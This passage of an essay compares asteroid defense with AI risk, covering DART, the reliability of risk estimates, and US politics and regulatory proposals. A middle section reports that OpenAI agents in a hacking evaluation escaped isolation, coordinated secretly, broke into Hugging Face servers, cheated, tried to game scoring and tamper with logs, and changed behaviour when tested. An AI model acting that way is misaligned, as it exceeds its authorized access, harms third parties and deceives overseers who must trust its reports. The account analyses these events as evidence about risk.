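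The most important measurement, Dimorphos's mass, is still to come. Once Hera has measured it, scientists can calculate the recoil factor without guessing the density. In the University of Illinois' *NASA's DART mission changed orbit of asteroid Didymos around sun* (2026), Siegfried Eggl, one of Makadia's co-authors, welcomed the chance to check their predictions against Hera's data. If ESA's original orbiter had been there in 2022, scientists might have known the mass four years earlier.

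### What one impact leaves open

DART showed that a spacecraft can find and hit a small asteroid on its own and that the impact can move the asteroid by a useful amount. Nobody knows how much recoil another asteroid would produce. Cheng and colleagues wrote that deflection missions would work much better if recoil from the debris more than doubled the spacecraft's push "across a wide range of asteroid types", but DART tested only one asteroid. A solid rock, a lump of metal or a looser heap might respond differently.

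The test also provided little evidence about deflecting the larger asteroids that prompted the campaign. A 1 km asteroid as dense as Dimorphos would have about 290 times its mass. Under the same rule of thumb, and with the same recoil, moving it by one Earth radius would take nearly 40 DARTs even with a century of warning. Engineers would need much heavier or faster spacecraft, or a nuclear explosive set off near the asteroid to vaporize part of its surface. Byers and Boley cite a 2007 NASA report that rated such explosions 10 to 100 times as effective as the alternatives. DART did not test nuclear explosives, or the slower method of flying a heavy spacecraft beside an asteroid so that the spacecraft's gravity pulls it off course.

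Small asteroids have the opposite problem, because one impact may push them too hard. 2024 YR4 is about 60 meters across and, if its density is similar, has roughly a sixteenth of Dimorphos's mass. In theory, one DART could change its speed by about 43 mm per second, enough to move it more than an Earth radius in a year. But a push that hard might break it up, and Byers and Boley warn that the fragments could cause several destructive explosions in the atmosphere. Whether the asteroid held together would depend on what it was made of, so a planner would want to send another spacecraft to look at it first.

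The push may also be in the wrong direction. A spacecraft can usually approach an asteroid much more easily from one side than from the other, and a push from the easier side may have to move the asteroid's path across most of Earth's width instead of a short way off the nearer edge. DART's planners didn't face this problem because their target posed no danger to Earth.

There is also no second spacecraft ready to launch, as Nancy Chabot complained in early 2026. NASA first funded DART in fiscal 2016, and the impact came about six years after that fiscal year ended. If 2024 YR4 had been on course to hit Earth, NASA would have had only eight years in all. Engineers could presumably work faster in an emergency, especially now that they have a design that worked. But each year they spent building would leave one less year for the push to shift the asteroid's path.

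Shortly before DART's impact, The Space Review suggested that a success might protect the budget for planetary defense. The success didn't do so immediately, since NASA underfunded NEO Surveyor in 2023.

### Who would give the order

Two international groups grew out of years of discussion at the United Nations and a General Assembly endorsement in 2013. One is IAWN, the network that warned governments about 2024 YR4. The other is the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies compare ways of deflecting an asteroid and advise on which missions would be possible. This group also considered 2024 YR4, but the danger passed before it had to recommend a mission.

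Neither group can order a launch, make a country pay for one, authorize a nuclear explosion in space or decide which country should bear the risk if a deflection falls short. Any agreement on these matters would also have to deal with the deflection dilemma.

Byers and Boley find that there is no agreement on who would make these decisions. The Security Council is an obvious candidate, but any of its five permanent members could veto a mission. A country that went ahead alone might argue that necessity excused breaking international law. That argument would be easier to make for a spacecraft like DART, whose use Byers and Boley consider largely uncontroversial in law, than for a nuclear explosive.

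## Whether the danger from AI can be shown as the asteroid danger was

The asteroid campaigners had no living victims to point to, but they had evidence that other scientists could check. They could count craters and asteroids, name an impact that had caused a mass extinction, and recalculate an orbit when somebody raised an alarm. After July 1994 they could also show photographs of a comet hitting Jupiter. People who fear a catastrophe from AI often compare it to an asteroid or comet, and the comparison is more convincing if they have similar evidence.

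### The comet as an argument

The physicist Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which publishes safety grades for AI companies. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked readers to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He thought people would expect humanity to rush to deflect it. He cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, and complained that the main responses had been denial, mockery and resignation. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs.

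Tegmark spends most of the essay answering excuses he had heard, rephrasing each as an excuse about an asteroid. Some people told him that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. He replied that nobody would keep quiet about an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. Others said that superintelligence would be too valuable to prevent, as some characters in *Don't Look Up* say of their comet. He was arguing for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that spring.

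Tegmark's comparison starts with an asteroid that astronomers have already found heading for Earth. The people who campaigned for asteroid defense knew of no such asteroid and were asking for telescopes to find out whether one existed. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming would say that Tegmark assumed what he needed to show.

Others have since used the comparison similarly. In *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira told David Sirota, who co-wrote the film's story, that he felt he was in the position of its scientists. Sirota agreed that the danger should be "front of mind" but said he was ultimately not a doomer. In July 2026 the blogger gcoleman86 reported in *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* that Tegmark now put the chance of superintelligence escaping human control above 90%.

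Founders Pledge quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's judgment that "no other existential risk is as well-handled" as asteroids. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he called the campaign a real success story but was "not that optimistic" about repeating it for other risks. He thought the astronomers had been a bit lucky with the comet and the films. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, and 1 in 10 for AI.

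Some journalists have drawn different lessons. In September 2026, Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* listed AI beside killer asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war to help readers keep the danger in perspective. That autumn, *L'intelligenza artificiale fa paura (a volte) anche a chi la costruisce*, in the Italian newspaper Domani, said AI was more like a destructive asteroid than like climate change or nuclear war, because the probability of disaster is hard to estimate. The opposite is true of asteroids. *Asteroid Detection*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls the asteroid risk "quite well-understood" compared with climate change and nuclear war.

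### Counting asteroids and polling experts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving AI forecasts the same authority as better-founded ones. They describe three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use records of past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. The second is to deduce the odds from a model of how a system works. The third, for forecasters who can do neither, is to offer a personal judgment and ask people to trust it.

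Narayanan and Kapoor call asteroids an exception among extinction risks because scientists can combine past cases with a model. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases, so they can extend the pattern to impacts that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this works only because an impact is a purely physical event.

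People have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as precedents for the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it. Some researchers have built models that estimate how much computing a human brain does and assume that a machine would need about as much. Even if that assumption is right, it would not show whether people would lose control of the machine. Estimates of the danger therefore rest on judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously.

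| Who | What they estimated | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, late 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%; three-quarters gave 1% or less | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI experts, late 2022 | The same | Median 3%; the middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI researchers who answered a 2022 survey | AI causes human extinction | Half gave at least 10% | Tegmark |
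| Ord, 2020 | Humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI within a century | 10% | 80,000 Hours |
| Tegmark, by July 2026 | Superintelligence escapes human control | Above 90% | gcoleman86 |

The first two rows come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran over several months. Participants explained their reasoning and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor say that critics have found serious flaws in the 2022 survey, including the possibility that the researchers who answered differ from those who didn't. The survey therefore only weakly supports Tegmark's statement about half of all AI researchers. All the surveys predate the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed some people's estimates.

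The numbers in the table don't all measure the same thing. Ord's 10% is a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. Tegmark's figure assumes that superintelligence exists, so his 90% should be compared with Ord's 20%. Although both are alarmed, their estimates differ by a factor of more than four.

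An asteroid's odds of hitting Earth also don't depend on whether people take the warning seriously, at least until someone can deflect it, but an AI forecast has to include a guess about what people will do. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes this century at 1 in 6, but at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly ignored the risks. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that because AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway, nobody can say clearly what the risk would be without any safety work.

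Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't show whom to believe about very unlikely events. They use a thought experiment:

1. Forecaster F always knows an event's true probability. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a number below 1%, so G also gives 1% to one-in-a-million events.
2. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, F and G give different answers for only about one event in 100.
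3. On those few events, F's average score is only slightly better, by very roughly 0.01 points under a common scoring rule. Over all events, F's advantage is about 0.0001.
4. Luck moves individual scores far more than that. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident that F was better.

The argument is strongest for tiny probabilities, because exaggeration is much easier to catch in someone who gives 10% to things that almost never happen. If an accurate forecaster gave 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, the chance that none would occur is about 1 in 38,000. But this only tests the forecaster on those events. Someone who predicts elections and wars very well may still be wrong about superintelligence, and there won't be a hundred AI catastrophes to check their forecasts against.

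People worried about AI can fairly reply that the asteroid estimate was less solid than the comparison suggests. Nobody knew how big an impact had to be to ruin harvests worldwide, so the highest estimate of a person's risk was 20 times the lowest. Even so, Congress asked for studies. Governments also have to decide what to do about AI, and if they do nothing, they are still judging that the danger is small.

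But astronomers could improve their estimate by looking for asteroids, and their survey cut the estimated risk about tenfold. Enough observations of asteroids bring people who started with different beliefs to the same estimate, which the essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* treats as the main difference between the two dangers. Nobody has proposed an observation that would do the same for a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 0.38% and an AI expert who puts it at 12%.

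AI therefore doesn't meet this condition. An advocate can truthfully say that many informed people think the danger is serious, but can't put AI in a table beside plane crashes and floods, as Chapman did with asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. Another reader pointed out that they seem very sure of this, given that they say nobody can estimate the risk. They answer that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify it. That is a reasonable rule for a free country, but it only assigns the burden of proof and doesn't reduce the danger.

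### An extinction on record

The Chicxulub crater showed that an impact could cause a mass extinction. The interviewers at 80,000 Hours observed that a rock hitting Earth is easy to understand, and asked Ord whether there were any asteroid deniers. He said there didn't seem to be any. No AI system has caused a comparable catastrophe.

The best substitute AI safety advocates have for the asteroid evidence is the history of other animals. Tegmark writes that people drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating it, because they were smarter and had other plans for its horns and habitat. Ord similarly says that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of abilities that only humans have. Both fear that people would be in the same position as these animals if they built something smarter than themselves.

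The rhino comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would have to be evil to be dangerous. It is weak evidence that such a machine will exist or that people couldn't control it. Unlike rhinos, which had no part in making humans, AI developers design and train their systems and test them before release, though their tests may miss something important.

The asteroid campaigners also had to extrapolate from their precedent, because the asteroids they worried about were much smaller than the one that hit Chicxulub, and nobody had seen what such an impact would do to harvests. But they were extrapolating from a large rock to a smaller one that does damage in the same way, while going from today's AI to superintelligence means extrapolating to a machine nobody has built.

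The lack of a precedent isn't reassuring either. Ord uses humanity's survival to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. People have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural events had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been 82%. The combined natural risk, including asteroids, is therefore probably not much above 1 in 10,000 per century. This argument doesn't work for AI, because people have lived with AI for less than a century and have never lived with superintelligence.

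The danger from AI can't be shown as the asteroid danger was, because AI is too new to have a long record of disasters. AI safety advocates therefore lack the kind of evidence that made the asteroid hazard hard to deny. This is a weaker objection to their campaign than it sounds, since any new technology would lack such a record, whether or not it was dangerous. Critics also have no long record of survival that would set a limit on the danger.

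### What would settle an alarm

When astronomers raised the alarm over the asteroid 2024 YR4, everyone knew that more observations would settle whether it would hit Earth. Those observations settled the question within a week of the peak in the estimated risk. Ord says that once astronomers have detected an asteroid, working out when it will hit is "just high school physics".

The nearest equivalent for AI is an evaluation, a test of what a system can do or tends to do. Evaluations are good at showing that a system has a dangerous ability, because one success is enough. They are much worse at showing that a system is safe, because one that behaves well in a thousand tests may behave badly in a situation nobody thought to test. An orbit calculation can rule out an impact for a century, but an evaluation covers one system under particular conditions, and the system's developer may replace it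 within months.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it can be to get a clear answer. During a test of hacking ability, its AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on a computer by itself, choosing each step.) According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, wants investigators of such incidents to find out several things:

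- which systems were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards
- whether the agents tried to deceive people or worked together
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether their training had rewarded such behavior
- whether the developer's remedy would remove the cause.

METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer with good records can answer most of the questions on the list, which concern what happened. The question about other circumstances matters most for the risk of catastrophe and is the hardest to answer, because records of one incident can't settle it and further tests can cover only some of the possible circumstances.

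AI researchers have some advantages over astronomers. They can rerun a system, change its instructions, retrain it and test it again. They can also read the reasoning that many systems write out as they work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff reviewed such records from a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. They found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of the company's systems had become more common during that run, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. This finding helps explain what the model did and suggests something to fix.

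However, the same records raise doubts about evaluations. Some agents spent much of their effort working out how the test would score them, and acted on what they concluded. Observing an asteroid doesn't change its path, but if an AI system can recognize a test and change its behavior to score better, good behavior in the test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

Outsiders also have much less access to evidence about AI than to evidence about asteroids. Dozens of observatories and instruments contributed published observations of 2024 YR4, and in 1998 astronomers at another institution could check Marsden's alarm for themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face break-in for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important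 to their conclusions, except where they noted it, but they could investigate only because OpenAI let them in.

Ord's description of supervolcanoes fits AI better than his description of asteroids does. If a lot of magma started moving under Yellowstone, he said, scientists would have very little idea whether an eruption would follow in one year or 70. They have never observed the signs that come before such an eruption. Similarly, when an AI agent breaks the rules, it may be an early sign of a catastrophe, or it may be a fault that engineers will fix, and researchers have no past AI catastrophes to compare it with.

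The danger from AI can be shown only partly in the way the asteroid danger was. Researchers can often establish what a particular AI system did, and sometimes why. But they have no test that could lower an estimated risk of losing control of AI from 3% to nearly zero in a week, as new observations can for the risk of an asteroid impact.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Shoemaker-Levy 9 let people watch a large impact without anyone getting hurt. The Hugging Face break-in is the best candidate for a similar demonstration of what could go wrong with AI. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. OpenAI gives this account of what happened:

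1. OpenAI was running agents through a set of 898 hacking tasks to learn how capable they were. It had reduced their usual safeguards and was supposed to be keeping them off the internet and apart from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks.
2. The agents found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. Nearly all the tasks they discussed, 93%, were among the 198 unsolved ones.
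3. Some of them went looking for solutions on outside services. From July 11 they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and got hold of some private data.
4. Most of the agents already had the correct answers by cheating. They had read about the test online and believed the scoring would also check how they had found each answer, so they kept going.
5. OpenAI's own version of the test made no such check, and the whole attack did nothing to improve their scores.

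The outside investigators confirm the main points. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of their report, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate used the unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had worked out a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

Several details of the incident support people who fear a catastrophe. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and at least one of them wrote that this was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of its goal. This is a small example of the danger Tegmark described, in which a capable system does harm without malice while pursuing a goal. OpenAI found that agents had also exchanged unauthorized messages during training, so the problem wasn't purely a product of the hacking test.

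People at OpenAI were slow to understand what was happening. A team there had seen some message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't realize what it meant. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Broad and Metz write that companies can simply shut off AI systems that go rogue, but OpenAI started shutting these agents down only after someone noticed them.

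The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could kill large numbers of people. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to pass a test. They didn't try to hurt anyone, and the reports don't describe them resisting shutdown. OpenAI had asked them to hack software and had reduced their safeguards, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary products would do the same. The agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored others' requests to stop.

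Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in September that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that he would worry more about a virus. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* also argues that AI companies are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, though it says they must eventually deal with the problem. The break-in makes it harder to say that AI agents acting outside their developer's control is only a hypothetical problem, but it doesn't refute either view.

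OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Critics have reason to be wary when a company describes its own product this way, because it makes the product sound powerful. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Forlini, a reporter for *Fortune*, also pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things. But Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and outside investigators described the same behavior. OpenAI's interests are therefore a reason to question its interpretation of the incident, but not to doubt that the break-in happened.

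The comet was a clearer demonstration than the Hugging Face break-in because it showed the feared event itself. A comet that could leave a mark the size of Earth on Jupiter would obviously be a disaster here. For AI to cause a global catastrophe, systems would have to become much more capable, pursue goals that led them to do enormous harm, and keep doing so after people tried to stop them. The break-in is evidence about part of this, mainly whether agents will pursue a goal past the limits set for them and whether developers will notice in time.

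In another way, the break-in was more informative than the comet. The impacts on Jupiter made the danger vivid but didn't change Earth's chance of being hit. The systems people fear may one day come from the same kind of company and training that produced the agents at OpenAI. The agents' behavior is therefore evidence about the danger itself, although nobody knows how much it should change anyone's estimate.

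As a demonstration of danger, the break-in is partly comparable to a comet hitting a planet. In 2020 Ord expected that more powerful AI would bring near misses that showed people what an uncontrolled system could do, and he thought these would probably "wake us up". The break-in fits that description fairly well. But someone who saw no danger of catastrophe before July 2026 can still dismiss it as a badly secured test, while nobody could dismiss the comet impact that way.

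## Whether AI offers the same politics

The astronomers had good evidence, but they did not get their survey until NASA's managers came to support it. People who fear a catastrophe from AI have a similar problem. Even if the break-in at Hugging Face had convinced everyone who read about it, somebody in power would still have to act, and somebody would have to bear the cost. AI safety advocates have far more public support and more allies in Congress than the astronomers had, but they also have rich opponents, which the astronomers never had.

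### What voters are worried about

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the pollsters, reports that eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

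Those answers required no sacrifice, and neither did the answers Pew got when it asked about asteroids. But Americans could act on their opinions in the elections of November 3, 2026. Many places voted on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

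Estimates of how much this influenced votes for Congress depend on how the pollster asked. In the NBC poll, 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war top Gallup's list of voters' priorities (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

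The exit poll and the pollster can both be right. A voter who rates issues one at a time can call both data centers and gas prices crucial, but if she has to pick the one that decided her vote, she will probably pick gas prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* describes the network's own exit poll in much this way, saying data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Cygnal's respondents weren't indifferent either. Asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

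These voters may not share the fears of AI safety advocates. An August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans found that 65% opposed having a data center in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Jobs are another worry. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers think technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

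Unlike asteroids, AI has given living people grievances. A truck driver who expects to lose his job and a family whose electricity bill has gone up can both vote, and either might support rules that also make a catastrophe less likely. But a politician can satisfy both of them without doing anything about catastrophe. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The main bills on dangerous AI systems had not advanced that far.

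### Who would lose money

Asteroid defense competed with other programs for NASA's budget, but it had no enemies. No company made money from leaving asteroids uncounted, so nobody spent money to defeat George Brown or Dana Rohrabacher because they supported counting them.

AI companies have a great deal of money at stake. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Congress gave NASA's asteroid-hunting space telescope $300 million for the same year, as Kiraly reports, which is about what the four companies planned to spend every four hours.

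This comparison exaggerates what safety rules would cost. A company required to report its accidents could still build nearly everything it had planned, and only a long pause would threaten most of the money invested. But so much is invested that companies have reason to fight even a small chance of a pause.

Two political networks fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, with money from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and other people worried about safety. Each network spent more on one election than NASA spent on the whole 1-kilometer survey.

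An optimist could point out that the AI industry is divided and that the side favoring stricter rules spent more. The astronomers had no such wealthy backers. Voters' dislike of AI may also have made the industry's money less effective. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in federal records that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

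The results are hard to interpret. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had backed many people in safe seats. In the most expensive race, a Democratic primary in New York, the networks spent over $20 million for and against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to beat him. Leading the Future then lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, after spending more than $4 million on it.

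The networks account for only part of the money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Much of it went to losing candidates. Bores, who had reason to want this to be true, concluded that allying with the worst of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

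But opponents of regulation don't need to win many elections, because they get most of what they want if Congress passes nothing. The astronomers also faced years of inaction, but it came only from indifference, and nobody was paying to prolong it.

### Looking for a cheap survey

The asteroid survey was easy to agree to because it had a measurable goal, finding 90% of the objects at least 1 km wide, and nobody outside astronomy had to do anything differently. Proposals for AI vary widely in what they would require, from paperwork to a permanent ban.

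| Proposal | Who supports it | What it would reveal | What AI companies would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in the House; the business group Leadership Now | What has already gone wrong | Tell the government about it |
| Independent testing and audits | The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Some of what a system can do, and how its developer manages it | Let outsiders in |
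| Tracking computing power | Nvidia, for some overseas customers | Where the most powerful chips are | Let others verify where their chips are |
| A "kill switch" | Lieu and Moran | Little | Keep the ability to stop their systems, and obey an order to do so |
| A pause | The campaign group Irreplaceable | Nothing by itself | Stop developing the most advanced systems |
| A ban on superintelligence | Senator Bernie Sanders | Nothing by itself | Give up their main ambition |

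Most of these proposals come from the December 2026 Associated Press story *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, on WPXI, and the monthly review *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

Tracking computing power looks most like Spaceguard. Companies train their largest AI systems on many specialized chips in buildings that are hard to hide, so a government could in principle list all those buildings, starting with the biggest. Lieu and Moran's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also sets a minimum size. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

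The similarity is limited. When astronomers found an asteroid and worked out its orbit, they could nearly always rule it out as a danger for a century. An official who finds a data center learns where it is, but not what the chips are computing or whether the result will be dangerous. The number of large asteroids also stays practically the same from year to year, so finding 90% of them is a meaningful goal. AI companies keep building, and a system below the limit this year may be as capable as one above it last year.

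Incident reporting is probably the cheapest proposal and the easiest to defend. It might even reduce the number of accidents, since a company that has to report them has a reason to avoid them, while a telescope has no effect on how many asteroids approach Earth. But the company also has a reason not to look very hard for accidents, and officials would have to decide what counts as one.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a definition can go wrong, even when lawmakers have a recent example to work from. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow or shut down the system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only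 systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might well have missed the event that prompted it, though Congress could fix this with a few words.

Independent testing comes closest to showing whether a particular system is dangerous. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Mills and others at a *Newsweek* event that liability law would be inadequate for an existential risk, and named incident reporting and testing before release as further safeguards. These would reduce the danger only if developers held back systems that failed. Otherwise they would just measure it, and not very well, because a system that passes may still misbehave outside the test.

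The main difference from the asteroid survey is that AI testing will threaten commercial interests. Astronomers found hundreds of large asteroids but never had to ask anyone to stop anything, because none was on course to hit Earth. An AI testing program that works will eventually find something alarming in a product that a company has spent billions on. The remedy, cheap until then, will become expensive, and the company will have a strong incentive to dispute the test.

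Supporters can reply that the astronomers also left the hard part for later. They asked for telescopes first, and DART flew only after people were used to the idea of planetary defense. Reports and tests might likewise make stronger measures easier to adopt, by giving officials experience and a record that both sides accept.

Stronger measures could also be abused. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government able to shut down AI systems could use that power against companies whose products generate content it dislikes. As in the deflection dilemma, the means of protection could also be misused. The libertarian institute wants a judge to hear the case for any shutdown, and a clear threshold for government action. It cites a draft by Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as contributing to the death or serious injury of more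 than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That is far below what Morrison's committee meant by a global catastrophe. A threshold as low as Anthropic's would cover accidents that people can easily imagine, which probably makes a law easier to pass. It would also catch some dangerous systems before they could do greater harm.

### Friends in Congress and a veto

For years the asteroid survey depended on Brown and a few others in the House, and it suffered when Brown lost his chairmanship. AI has many more sponsors, including Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican. In November 2026 House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran and two Democrats as chairs, and more than two dozen members had already joined, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. House Democrats have also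 elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, so one of the subject's main supporters will help to set the agenda, with more power over the whole House than Brown ever had.

The election helped too. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

The parties barely differed on asteroids, though, and the main obstacle was getting anyone to care. Even lawmakers who agree about the danger of AI disagree about who should make the rules. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have overridden state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of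 advanced AI. A later version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. After the election Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, and she was considering going ahead without him.

Some disputes over AI are ordinary turf fights. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January 2027, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The asteroid survey was too small to cause this kind of fight.

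President Trump is a bigger obstacle. He has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House, or slightly fewer if they win the last undecided seats, and 11 in the Senate. That is possible for a popular bill, but it would be hard to get those votes from Republicans who expect to run with the president's support. The Cato Institute welcomes the veto as a way to stop what the institute calls heavy-handed regulation and leave room for narrower laws.

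Trump has accepted a voluntary accord, which he signed in September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mainly on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Voluntary promises can work. NASA adopted the 1-kilometer goal though no law required it, and reached it only two years late. But NASA lost almost nothing by keeping its promise, and anyone could look up how many asteroids astronomers had found. The AI companies may have to delay a valuable product to keep theirs, and outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether they have kept them.

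Two other routes look more promising. One is through the states, which could never have run an asteroid program but can regulate companies that do business there. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that state laws were one reason she had become more optimistic about federal ones. A company that faces many different rules may come to prefer a single national standard, and Lieu has put that choice to the industry.

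The other route is to attach AI rules to a goal that more powerful people already have. NASA's budget for finding asteroids rose when the agency needed one for its astronauts to visit. In late 2026 lawmakers of both parties were trying to use the yearly defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, to limit chip sales to China. They want to stay ahead of China, but officials who can track chips for that purpose could also use the records to find out who is training very large AI systems. The drawback is that the president also uses fear of China to argue against slowing down.

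### Warnings from the people building it

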